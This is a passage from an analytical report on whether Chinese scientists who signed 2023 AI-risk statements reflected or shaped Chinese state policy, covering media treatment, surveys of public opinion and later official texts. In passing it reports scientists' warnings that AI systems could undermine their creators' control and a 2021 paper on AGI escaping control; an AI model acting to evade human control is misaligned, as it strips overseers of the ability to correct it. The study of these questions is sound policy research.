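The government also used the Initiative to defend China's interests against countries that were trying to keep advanced technology from it. It opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and interference with the AI supply chain. Of the texts in the table, only Zhang Jun's speech includes a similar complaint. The government wanted any new international institution to come out of discussions at the United Nations, while the Ditchley signatories asked for an international coordination process without saying who would host it.

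The Chinese government came closest to the scientists' view of the danger by signing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries agreed that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the strongest models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Neither the Initiative nor Zhang Jun's speech contains the word "catastrophic", which China accepted here in a text drafted for a British summit. The declaration lets each country choose policies that suit its "national circumstances", which made the stronger language easier to accept.

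China's leaders have since used more of the scientists' vocabulary. According to MIRI, Xi called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". He was not on record as saying this in 2023, and his later words do not make the 2023 signatures official statements.

### Xi Jinping's letter to Yao

In mid-2024, less than a year after Yao signed the October paper and the Ditchley statement, Xi sent him a letter that Chinese state media published. People have cited it as evidence that China's leadership takes Yao's warnings seriously. Singer and colleagues describe it as praise for his scientific work. Sheehan told Colville that Xi was congratulating Yao on 20 years of working in China. The letter was a reply (回信), according to the headline that Singer and colleagues cite, so Yao had written first.

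The occasion is enough to explain the letter. Yao had returned from the United States in 2004 to become a dean at Tsinghua, and a leader who wants other eminent scientists to return has an obvious reason to thank him publicly. Neither description of the letter mentions AI risk.

The letter shows that Yao's signatures had not lost him official favour. Xi could have sent it whether he agreed with the warnings, thought them harmless or had never considered them. At around the same time, on 4 July 2024, Yao spoke at the government-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said of a new species more powerful than people that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He had been giving such warnings for at least a year when the organisers gave him this prominent platform. His appearance there is better evidence than the letter that officials tolerated his views on risk, but neither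 shows that they agreed with him.

### The argument from official consent

Some foreign readers reason that no Chinese academic would sign a text like these without official consent, so that the signatures must show what the state thinks. The full argument has five premises:

1. The signatories worked at institutions that the state runs or backs.
2. The Communist Party supervises those institutions.
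3. People at such institutions need permission to sign a political text with foreigners, or to attend a meeting abroad that produces one.
4. These signatories asked for permission and received it.
5. Officials who give permission agree with what the person signs.

The seven signatories' employers are a matter of record, and the state runs or backs all of them.

The Party also supervises universities. According to Singer and colleagues, university presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives. But supervising a university's priorities is not the same as approving each professor's signature, and none of the seven was a university president.

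The need for permission is harder to establish, and it may have differed between texts. A university can approve or refuse a trip to England, but it would have far less opportunity to stop someone from filling in a web form, which is how most people signed the pause letter. The associate professor in Nanjing told the South China Morning Post that he disagreed with parts of that letter, which suggests that he had not cleared his signature with anyone, though he may have. If he had not, his case alone would disprove the claim that no Chinese academic signs without consent.

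A rule about travel would not show that the Chinese state approved the Ditchley statement. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the attendees produced the statement at the meeting, so an official who approved a trip beforehand could have seen a draft at most. Showing that the state approved the text would require evidence about particular people, such as an application from Yao or a reply from his university. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang HongJiang held prominent posts, so general facts about the Chinese system make it plausible that they had permission, but those facts do not show that any of them asked for it.

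The pattern of signatures is slight evidence against central direction. Zeng signed the May statement but did not co-write the October paper, and Yao did the reverse. Xue, who chaired the committee, signed only one of the texts. A government that wanted to send a message through its scientists would probably have had them sign the same thing. Separate invitations and personal judgement explain the differences more easily.

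Even if all seven had asked for and received permission, their superiors might still have disagreed with them. Universities let professors say things the administration doesn't believe. If permission meant agreement, the Chinese state would have called in March for a six-month halt to training the strongest models and in October for a worldwide limit on computing power. It would also have endorsed Zeng's claim about extinction in July, at a meeting where its own ambassador avoided the subject, and the termination of open-source copies the day before its vice minister called for sharing the technology.

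A more modest version of the argument is much more convincing. Senior academics in China know roughly which subjects will get them into trouble, and people who advise ministries have more to lose than most. They could have judged for themselves, without asking permission, that a warning about AI was safe to sign. If so, the signatures show that the subject was not forbidden in 2023, and perhaps that well-connected people expected officials to tolerate it. The same reasoning makes the missing names harder to interpret, because an academic who shared Yao's fears but felt less secure in his position might have kept quiet, and nobody can distinguish him from one who thought the danger imaginary.

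## How Chinese media treated the statements and their signatories

Chinese newspapers and broadcasters answer to the Party more directly than professors do, so their coverage of the 2023 statements is another clue to how comfortable officials were with the warnings. The known coverage is patchy. A Shanghai newspaper devoted a full page to the dangers of AI and asked Zeng Yi why he had signed the pause letter, and Tsinghua University's AI industry institute published the full Ditchley statement in Chinese. Chinese-language reports of the May statement are harder to find, and the fullest known report names none of the statement's three Chinese signers.

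### The pause letter in Shanghai and Hong Kong

*Wenhui Bao*, which published the interview with Zeng on 12 May, belongs to a press group under Shanghai's Party committee. Shen wrote both the interview and a longer report on the same page. The interview's headline was a question about why Zeng had signed, and its introduction described him as a Chinese scientist among the letter's thousand or so signatories.

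The newspaper presented the danger as everyone's problem. In an editor's note, it asked whether humans would turn out to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence, and said that this time nobody could stand aside. But the word for extinction, 灭绝, does not appear on the page. The report does use 实存风险, which a translation program could easily turn into "existential risk", but in context it means a risk that has become real, as opposed to a potential one. The newspaper mentions humanity dying out only in its summary of a story by the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which people perish because they never make mistakes.

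Shen also gave the pause letter a milder meaning than intended. After translating the letter's four questions, Shen's report said that the signers were not worried about AI overtaking human intelligence, but feared it would drain human existence of meaning and break up social relations. That describes some signers fairly well, but one of the four questions is about nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace people.

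Most of the other experts in the report were calmer than Zeng. Under a heading that said people had not been slow to put a bridle on AI, the report cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT, a British policy paper and China's draft rules on generative AI, published on 11 April. It put China roughly level with the European Union in making such rules, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua thought that people were responding in good time. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a safety company that identifies AI-generated content, said the technology would be less frightening if people could reliably identify such content. Another heading advised readers to control technology with technology instead of being anxious. The page could leave readers thinking that Zeng had a point but that regulators and engineers already had the problem under control.

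The page contains some suspicion of American business. Shen complained that OpenAI was moving too fast, writing that it knew the risks of its models but was unwilling to pause and expected society to prepare itself. Nobody on the page suggested that the warnings themselves were a commercial trick.

Chinese media treated Zeng as a public intellectual and valued his advice on many subjects. He said that dealing with AI's threats was as important as dealing with climate change, and possibly more urgent. Asked what children should learn, he recommended psychology and philosophy over an early start with AI. He also wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs to use AI.

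Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, owned by the mainland company Alibaba, had interviewed other signers in April. The newspaper reported in its headline that several Chinese experts backed a call "by Musk and others". This put the Chinese signers first, but as supporters of a campaign that readers would associate with an American billionaire.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue Lan headed, used a foreigner, Stuart Russell, to explain the letter. Its English-language feature, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), identified him as a member of the institute's academic committee. Russell said he had asked Microsoft whether its system had internal goals and was told, "We haven't the faintest idea." The short item took the danger seriously but used an American company as its example of recklessness, and it did not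 mention Zeng or any other Chinese signer.

### The extinction sentence in the week after its release

The May statement reached readers in China and Hong Kong in different forms through five outlets. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher ran a brief item on the day of the release, *OpenAI CEO and 350 other AI industry professionals sign an open letter* (2023). RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, followed the next morning with *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023). TechNode published its count of Chinese signers the same day. Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American business magazine, translated a report by Bove (2023), and the English-language Global Times published Zeng's essay.

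| Outlet | Date | Chinese signers | Term for the danger | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCatcher | 30 May | None in the headline | "Extinction risk" | OpenAI's chief executive |
| RTHK | 31 May | None in the opening | "Risk of extinction" | Experts' appeal to world leaders |
| TechNode | 31 May | All three | "Extinction" | Chinese and foreign experts together |
| Fortune China (Bove) | 3 June | None | 灭绝风险 (extinction risk) | Altman, and critics of the statement |
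| Global Times | 4 June | Zeng, as author | "Existential risk" | A danger that all countries share |

Only TechNode, which publishes in English, both used the word "extinction" and named all three Chinese signers. It also noted that Zeng had co-written a 2020 article on overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics.

Other outlets may have left out the Chinese names without deciding to, because they relied on American sources. The Center for AI Safety opened its press release with Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and ChainCatcher took its story from the New York Times. A journalist had to read the signatory list itself to find Zhang Ya-Qin, and would have needed some knowledge of Tsinghua to recognise Zhan Xianyuan.

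Fortune China's translation made the danger sound more extreme than the American original did. In the original, Bove wrote that some experts considered it counterproductive to discuss AI's future "existential risks" while misinformation and bias were already doing damage. Others argued that chief executives such as Altman talked about existential risks to distract people from those problems. The translation uses 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", both times, which is narrower and more alarming.

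This article comes closest to treating the warning as a product of American companies' self-interest. But the accusation came from critics whose views Bove reported, and Fortune China passed it on to Chinese readers. It also fits the laboratory heads much better than the other signers. Altman might gain from talk of distant dangers, but a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had no chatbot to protect from criticism. Leaving out Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan made the accusation look stronger than it was, although the article did mention Hinton and Bengio, who were not running AI companies either.

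Fortune China printed the English original below the translation. The article presents China as a competitor that Hinton assumes would not stop. He explains that he did not sign the pause letter "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". The article does not mention the three Chinese scientists who had just signed a warning.

### Zeng's essay in the Global Times

The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. It is best known abroad for nationalist commentary and has a reputation for attacking the United States. It published Zeng's essay in English five days after the May statement came out. In it, Zeng warned of a shared danger, blamed no country, and proposed a committee of all countries.

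The editors also changed the title. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance calls the essay "Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI", which reassures readers that caution will help the industry. The Global Times title, "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety", is more urgent and does not mention development.

Zeng's own wording was more reserved. In the institute's copy of his essay, he never uses the word "extinction" or says that he signed either statement. He attributes both to "international scholars and industry experts", so a reader unaware that he had signed them could have taken him for an outside commentator. The list of his positions below the essay includes seats on China's national governance committee and UNESCO's expert group.

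The essay shows that a Party-owned newspaper was willing to let a Chinese scientist defend the pause letter and the May statement to foreign readers. It is much weaker evidence of what the same group would print for domestic readers, because the Chinese-language Global Times is a separate edition. No Chinese version of the essay has been found in that edition.

### The central media and the problem of silence

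No report of the May statement has turned up from the state news agency Xinhua, the Chinese edition of the Global Times, or CGTN, the international arm of state television. None has turned up from The Paper, a Shanghai news site; 36Kr, which covers start-ups; or Jiqizhixin, which specialises in AI. It is unclear how the People's Daily, state television's domestic channels, the business magazine Caixin and the Chinese edition of Science and Technology Daily handled the statement.

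These gaps are weak evidence, because search engines cover the Chinese press of 2023 poorly. 36Kr and Jiqizhixin follow foreign AI news closely, so they probably didn't both ignore a story that a cryptocurrency site reported the same day. Reports probably existed, some perhaps with the Chinese names, and are now hard to find.

Censorship may have limited coverage of the extinction statement. Sheehan told Colville that China's internet regulator constantly tells the big platforms how to cover events that worry it, so an instruction about the statement would have been routine. But nobody has produced one, and a general ban is hard to reconcile with the page in *Wenhui Bao* or with Fortune China's repeated use of 灭绝风险. A quieter request to keep the subject off front pages would be consistent with the surviving coverage, but a lack of interest among editors could also explain it. Chinese newsrooms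 had plenty of other AI stories in the spring and summer of 2023, including the new rules and the rush of domestic companies to launch chatbots.

The state's English-language media continued to cover signatories after they signed. In July, seven weeks after the May statement, China Daily reported Zeng's appearance at the Security Council. In late November, a month after the Ditchley statement, Sixth Tone, which belongs to the same Shanghai press group as *Wenhui Bao*, reported Zhang Ya-Qin's call for more spending on AI safety. If officials had been angry with either man, these outlets would probably have stopped quoting him.

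### Ditchley on Tsinghua's website and Bletchley in the press

No mainland press report of the Ditchley meeting has been found. The best-known newspaper account appeared in the Financial Times. The fullest Chinese account came from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, which published the entire statement in Chinese, followed by the English, so Chinese readers could see both its claim of existential risk and its demand for red lines.

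The notice also publicized the institute, giving its dean's full titles and mentioning that Zhang HongJiang was one of its visiting professors. It named eight of the 19 signatories, and four of the first five were Chinese: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang HongJiang and Zeng. Russell, who had convened the meeting with two of those four, came sixth. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had made the signatories' nationality the news by promoting the statement as an agreement between "China and the West", while the Chinese notice only listed the countries they came from.

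Some Chinese readers may have misjudged the subject from the meeting's name, 人工智能安全国际对话, because the Party had mostly used *anquan* (安全) to mean political stability and control of content, as Sheehan told Colville. Reading the full text would have corrected that impression.

Tsinghua AIR's English notice of 6 November included far less than its Chinese one. It quoted the call for coordinated action but left out the rest of the statement, including the sentence about existential risk. Apart from Zhang Ya-Qin, it named only Bengio, Yao and Russell, and a misplaced title makes Yao look like a professor at Berkeley. The institute gave the stronger version to its Chinese readers, which does not fit the suspicion of some foreigners that Chinese scientists issue such warnings mainly for Western audiences. However, a university website reaches far fewer people than a newspaper.

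English-language state media focused on the Bletchley summit, which began the day after the Ditchley statement appeared. On 2 November, the Global Times published *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) in its diplomacy section, with China first in the headline and a photograph of Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui beside his American and British counterparts. The next day, *Countries pledge AI safety cooperation at UK summit* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported in China Daily that "some scientists" warned of a risk to humanity's very existence. The article's opening named none of them, though four scientists in China had signed such a warning three days earlier.

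Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of Wu's ministry, took a similar position on its English site. Tang (2023), in *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety*, began by calling the risks of fast-developing AI a worldwide priority. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post, which had interviewed pause-letter signers in April, ran a Reuters report, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), with Wu in the picture and his offer of collaboration below the headline.

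All four articles presented AI risk as a shared problem, as the scientists had, but governments were now dealing with it, and the Chinese person in the photographs was a vice minister. Editors anywhere would probably have made the same choice, since 28 countries signing a declaration is bigger news than 19 academics signing one. Still, foreigners relying on these reports would have understood China's official position much better than what Yao or Zeng had said.

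Tsinghua's sites remained the most reliable source of the scientists' texts in Chinese. When the October paper by Bengio and colleagues appeared in *Science* in May 2024, the university's public policy school translated it in full. The school's introduction named Yao as one of the paper's three leading authors and gave the Tsinghua posts of Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue. It did not mention the fourth Chinese author, Gao Qiqi, who worked at a university in Shanghai.

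Some of this material was reposted from other sources. In September 2024 Tsinghua AIR posted an account of the Venice meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), with a note that it came from the organisers' account on the messaging service WeChat. The headline describes AI safety as a "global public good" and global cooperation as urgent. The repost shows that the university was willing to publish the organisers' message under its own name, but not that its staff chose the words.

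Tsinghua still treats the 2023 meeting as an achievement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice on this year's London meeting, credits Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin with founding the series alongside Bengio and Russell. Xue's institute is blunter in English than it was in 2023, when it left Russell to make the case for a pause. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) is its May report on Xue's appearance at a public meeting in Washington convened by Senator Bernie Sanders.

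## How widely other Chinese researchers and the public agreed

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May statement, but no head of a Chinese company building large language models is on record as signing any of the five 2023 texts. The three Chinese signers TechNode counted on the May statement and the October paper's four Chinese authors all worked at universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Among the mainland signatories at Ditchley Park, the closest to such a role was Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research centre.

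The pause letter leaves more room for doubt because it has so many names. The South China Morning Post found founders among the signers, but they ran small start-ups in software and connected devices. A more important name is Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has been both president and chairman of the Beijing Academy, which developed *Wudao*, one of China's first series of language models. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, Huang signed the letter. In mid-2025 he still credited it, implausibly, with delaying GPT-5, so his signature is unlikely to have been forged. Zeng was therefore probably not the only prominent mainland scientist to sign.

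### What the companies said

A missing name may mean that the person disagreed, preferred to keep quiet or never heard from the organisers. Several companies, however, clearly disagreed with the pause. China Daily (2023) reported that on 30 March 2023 "leading Chinese tech companies" said they did not want a halt or slowdown and promised to develop AI responsibly instead.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, was the most outspoken. In a post on the social media platform Weibo, reported by China Daily, he wrote that failing to develop large models was the biggest security risk, because they would bring a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive. He thought it was too early to worry about the dangers because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* reports that he also said a pause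 would not hamper China's progress.

By Zhou's own estimate, the letter's request did not apply to his company, 360, and he would have gained time to catch up if American laboratories had stopped. He rejected the idea that large models were dangerous enough to stop, and he had a commercial reason for doing so. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) lists 360 among the companies that had already shown work on such models.

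Four days later, the state-owned China Daily took the other side in an unsigned opinion piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The piece called a suspension the only way to keep such systems from becoming uncontrollable and mentioned risks to human survival. The caption of the photograph above it repeated the companies' refusal.

Some company leaders signed later statements, so their absence from the 2023 statements is weak evidence that they rejected the scientists' concerns. Sheehan notes that Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed the statement from the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement that September, according to the organisers' list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

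### Senior scientists outside the group

Gao Wen, the Peking University scientist who led the Politburo's study session on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that artificial general intelligence might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people. He and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". At the World AI Conference in July 2024, however, Gao described such AI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao was arguing for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

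Gao's two positions are compatible, since the first is about what would happen if someone built general AI and the second is about when someone might build it. But someone who holds both has less reason than Yao to call the danger urgent.

Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper with six other researchers, "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". It is almost certainly the one Sheehan credits to Gao, so the two men's early warnings should count as one. The paper traced the danger to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". According to the Logogram essay, the argument is muddled. The paper uses "consciousness" both for an ability to learn that the researchers want machines to have and for the quality that lets machines escape control. It also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way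 to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult.

Huang expects general AI around 2045. He has never withdrawn his support for the pause, but in 2025 he argued that the right response to danger was to speed up defences, as one would build a stronger shield rather than blunt a sharp spear. His academy has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Bo (张钹), who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". This resembles Zeng's short-term argument, that a system can be dangerous because it understands so little. At the time, Zhang Bo was concerned with fraud using deepfakes and dismissed the risk that people would use AI to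 make weapons. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is chief scientist of the safety company RealAI, so he has some financial interest in the subject.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took up the subject later. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The slogan would be hard to enforce because nobody has a common scale for the two. But his laboratory does a lot of safety research, including some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

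Gao Wen, Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen did not sign the May statement at its release, the October paper or the Ditchley statement, so more senior Chinese scientists voiced concern publicly than those lists suggest. They were probably not performing for foreigners, since most of the remarks in the Logogram essay come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted in English. According to the essay, some experts may still speak about safety partly to appear far-sighted. Its subjects were also chosen for being vocal, so their remarks do not show what most senior researchers thought.

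Younger researchers were also taking an interest. In the autumn of 2023, Chinese university teams published long surveys of alignment research. The surveys show that these teams considered the field worth learning, which is a much weaker claim than that AI might kill everyone. Sheehan found that Chinese technical work on safety increased in 2024 but came mostly from leading universities, with relatively little from the top AI companies.

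### Two surveys about a pause

Within days of the pause letter's release, Zeng's team at the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance surveyed members of the Chinese public about it. *Voices from China* reports the answers of 566 people who completed the anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April 2023. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, covers 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. Corvino and Li recruited them on 18–20 April 2024 through online forums open only to each university's students, and paid each one between 3 and 20 yuan.

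| | Zeng's team, 2023 | Corvino and Li, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause proposed | Six months or more, for training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Six months or more, worldwide, for developing large-scale AI systems |
| In favour | 27.39%, plus 5.65% who wanted to pause all large-model research | 35.16% |
| Against | 30.57% | 43.29% |
| Other answers | 29.51% thought a pause would not work | 21% neutral or uncertain |
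| Support for rules | 90.81% for a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework | 85.3% for government regulation |

In the 2023 survey, supporters of either kind of pause outnumbered opponents by only 187 to 173, which is effectively a tie. Respondents also chose to take part, and 92% already knew about large AI models, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of the population. Zeng had signed the letter he was asking about, but this is less worrying because only a third of respondents agreed with him.

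When the team asked respondents for their reasons, supporters of a pause mentioned opaque models, misuse, unemployment and the fear that AI might enslave or destroy humanity. The published results do not show how many respondents feared extinction. Some opponents thought large models were overrated, and others said nobody could stop the work. One called the appeal "just a show". Overall, 86% of respondents expected continued work on large models to be good for society.

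The published report says in one place that people who work on large models made up 45.71% of those who opposed the pause, and in another that 45.71% of them opposed it. Only the second claim fits the numbers. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of people is 45.71% of 173, since 79 would be 45.66% and 80 would be 46.24%. But 32 out of 70 is 45.71%, and 57 out of 70 is 81.43%, the share of the same group that supported mandatory rules. People who work on large models were therefore more likely to oppose the pause than respondents as a whole, though the group may have had only 70 members.

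The 90.81% is limited evidence of concern about catastrophe, because people can support rules for large models without fearing one. The team asked about rules for every large model used in "social services", without mentioning the rules' cost or content. By the team's count, 82.66% of Chinese opponents of the pause supported such rules.

Only 17.32% of the students Corvino and Li surveyed thought AI could pose a threat to the human race, and 63.71% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet half expected AI to become more intelligent than people one day, so at least three in ten expected AI to surpass people but did not see it as a threat. These students did not accept the step from greater intelligence to threat, on which Zeng's long-term argument depends.

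When students picked the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk was still the second most common choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. This is compatible with the low figure for extinction, because a student could pick the most concerning risk without thinking any of them likely.

Americans also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. But they were much more supportive of a pause, with 51% in favour and 25% against.

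About 61% of the students thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The article's summary gives this figure and the 85.3% for regulation as 7% and 31%, apparently because the digits before the decimal points dropped out. Both answers matched government policy, and the students had given their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities may have influenced some replies. They also warn against applying the results to the rest of the country, since the students attended its two most elite universities.

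The two surveys cannot show whether support for a pause rose or fell in the year between them, because they reached different populations. The student survey also left out an option from the 2023 survey, that a pause would fail, which some of the 43% of students who opposed a pause might have chosen.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Later polls have found the same general optimism. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. A March 2026 New York Times article, reprinted by Malaysia's The Star as *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), discussed the reasons. Chinese companies focus on practical uses, and most of their leading models are free. Many people have also seen technology improve their lives within a generation.

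Another reason is that Chinese people hear less criticism of AI. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent trade unions, which are among AI's most vocal critics in the West. Polls in China therefore reflect how people feel about AI as it has been presented to them. Still, some parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government to block anything harmful. Such trust may help explain why the students were both optimistic about AI and strongly in favour of regulating it.

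The worries that have grown since mostly concern things other than extinction. Game developers and film-makers are concerned about copyright, and a feminist group has complained about sexual deepfakes. *AI Transition* (2026), a survey of chatbot users by the investment bank Citi, found anxiety about jobs mixed with hope of new income. The sceptics in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* complain of hype, poorly coordinated deployment and effects on workers, though they also mention safety.

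In September 2026 the New York Times reported that warnings of AI doom seemed remote and Western to many in China, where the authorities could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down and cutting off the internet (reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026). According to a summary of the report on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, many in Chinese technology circles and the media regard such warnings as "fear marketing" meant to slow American companies' Asian competitors. Concordia AI's head of AI safety suggested that technology looks more like a companion than a destroyer because Chinese tradition treats people and everything else, including AI, as parts of one nature. Zeng doesn't fit this explanation well, since he writes about living in harmony with AI and still signed the most warnings.

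A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers think the danger is further off. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not publicly warn of extinction as Altman has done. They are also working on AI that improves AI, but they have less computing power, are progressing more slowly, and believe such AI is a long way from the point where it might escape control. Engineers at top Chinese laboratories gave similar reasons in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

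Zhou Hongyi made much the same argument in 2023, when he put the gap between Chinese and American models at two years. By September 2026, Chinese researchers were describing the gap as months or more, and Chan called the best Chinese models nearly as powerful as the American ones. Some engineers still thought the threat was distant, so being behind probably doesn't fully explain that view.

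## Whether the signatures changed Chinese policy

Many Chinese developers still thought the danger remote in 2026, but by then Chinese officials had written about loss of control of AI in several documents. The scientists who signed the 2023 statements deserve credit for this only if senior scientists voiced concern abroad, policymakers listened to them at home, the concern then appeared in official texts, and institutions followed.

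The scientists voiced concern abroad, but it is hard to test whether their signatures changed Chinese policy. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi also advised officials, spoke at Chinese conferences and worked on policy documents, so officials could have listened to them without caring what they had signed.

### Access to officials

Singer and colleagues call these men policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who use their connections to get an idea accepted and then get an institution to take it up. They argue that respected Chinese signatories of the May statement and Chinese guests at Bletchley made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy. Their study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and articles, but it cites no official who said that a statement had changed his mind.

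The clearest evidence that the scientists had access to officials comes from the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. The scientists recommended their red lines, including one against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' control and tended to do so, and again took their statement to senior officials.

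The organisers did not name any of these officials, and they had an interest in reporting a warm reception. Still, the meetings brought the scientists' text to people in government, while the published accounts of Ditchley do not mention a government audience in Beijing. If any joint statement directly influenced Chinese officials, the March 2024 statement is more likely to have done so than any of the 2023 texts, though the Beijing meeting probably would not have happened without Ditchley.

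### The phrase "human control"

In September 2021, the expert committee that Xue chaired published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The document came out 18 months before the pause letter, so the signatures cannot have introduced the demand for human control into Chinese policy documents.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative contained almost the same words in October 2023. Sheehan thinks this raised the phrase from one ministry's soft law to a principle that the top leadership endorsed. The Ditchley statement cannot have caused this, because Xi announced the Initiative on the day the Ditchley meeting opened, 13 days before the scientists published the statement. The spring letters came earlier, but Zeng was the only member of the expert committee known to have signed either.

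Xi used the phrase again in Shanghai in July 2026, according to MIRI. Xue's committee therefore seems to have influenced official language through its routine advice to a ministry. The signatures may have helped in a smaller way. The phrase had been in a ministry document for two years before leaders took it up in 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and the worldwide alarm that followed, and the Chinese signers were a small part of that alarm.

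The spring letters may have made the subject more respectable, but they did not make China's first rules on chatbots stricter. Regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, after the pause letter, and final rules in July, after the May statement. Singer and colleagues write that the final version was less restrictive and called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, because the government wanted AI to help revive economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

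### The Third Plenum

The strongest evidence that top leaders took up the concern is a clause in the decision of the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which Communist Party leaders set out economic and social policy. In the official translation, the leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

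The clause does not define the risks, so analysts have looked at its position in the document. It appears in the national security section, under public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity. A separate section covers content from generative AI. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, rather than politically sensitive chatbot answers.

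The Party's commentary is less clear. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu Province later called in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The Economist went further and described the plenum as Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". MIRI quoted that judgement in the April 2026 edition of its memo on Chinese AI governance but left it out of the two later editions.

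The timing is reasonably consistent with the scientists having had some influence. The plenum came nine months after Ditchley, four months after the Beijing meeting, and weeks after Xi's published letter to Yao. But the explainer's list contains none of the dangers in the scientists' statements. The clause shows that the leadership regarded AI as a possible source of large-scale harm, a considerably weaker claim than Yao and Zeng had made.

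Party leaders said more in April 2025, when the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues thought this might reflect the influence of the scientists around CnAISDA, which had launched two months earlier. The wording is poor evidence of that influence, because Chinese officials plan for many hazards in these terms, and the Third Plenum had already asked for monitoring and early warning of biological risks.

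### The safety frameworks

The government's most detailed discussion of extreme risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In 2023 that regulator dealt almost entirely with online content, so its sponsorship of a text on loss of control is a considerable change.

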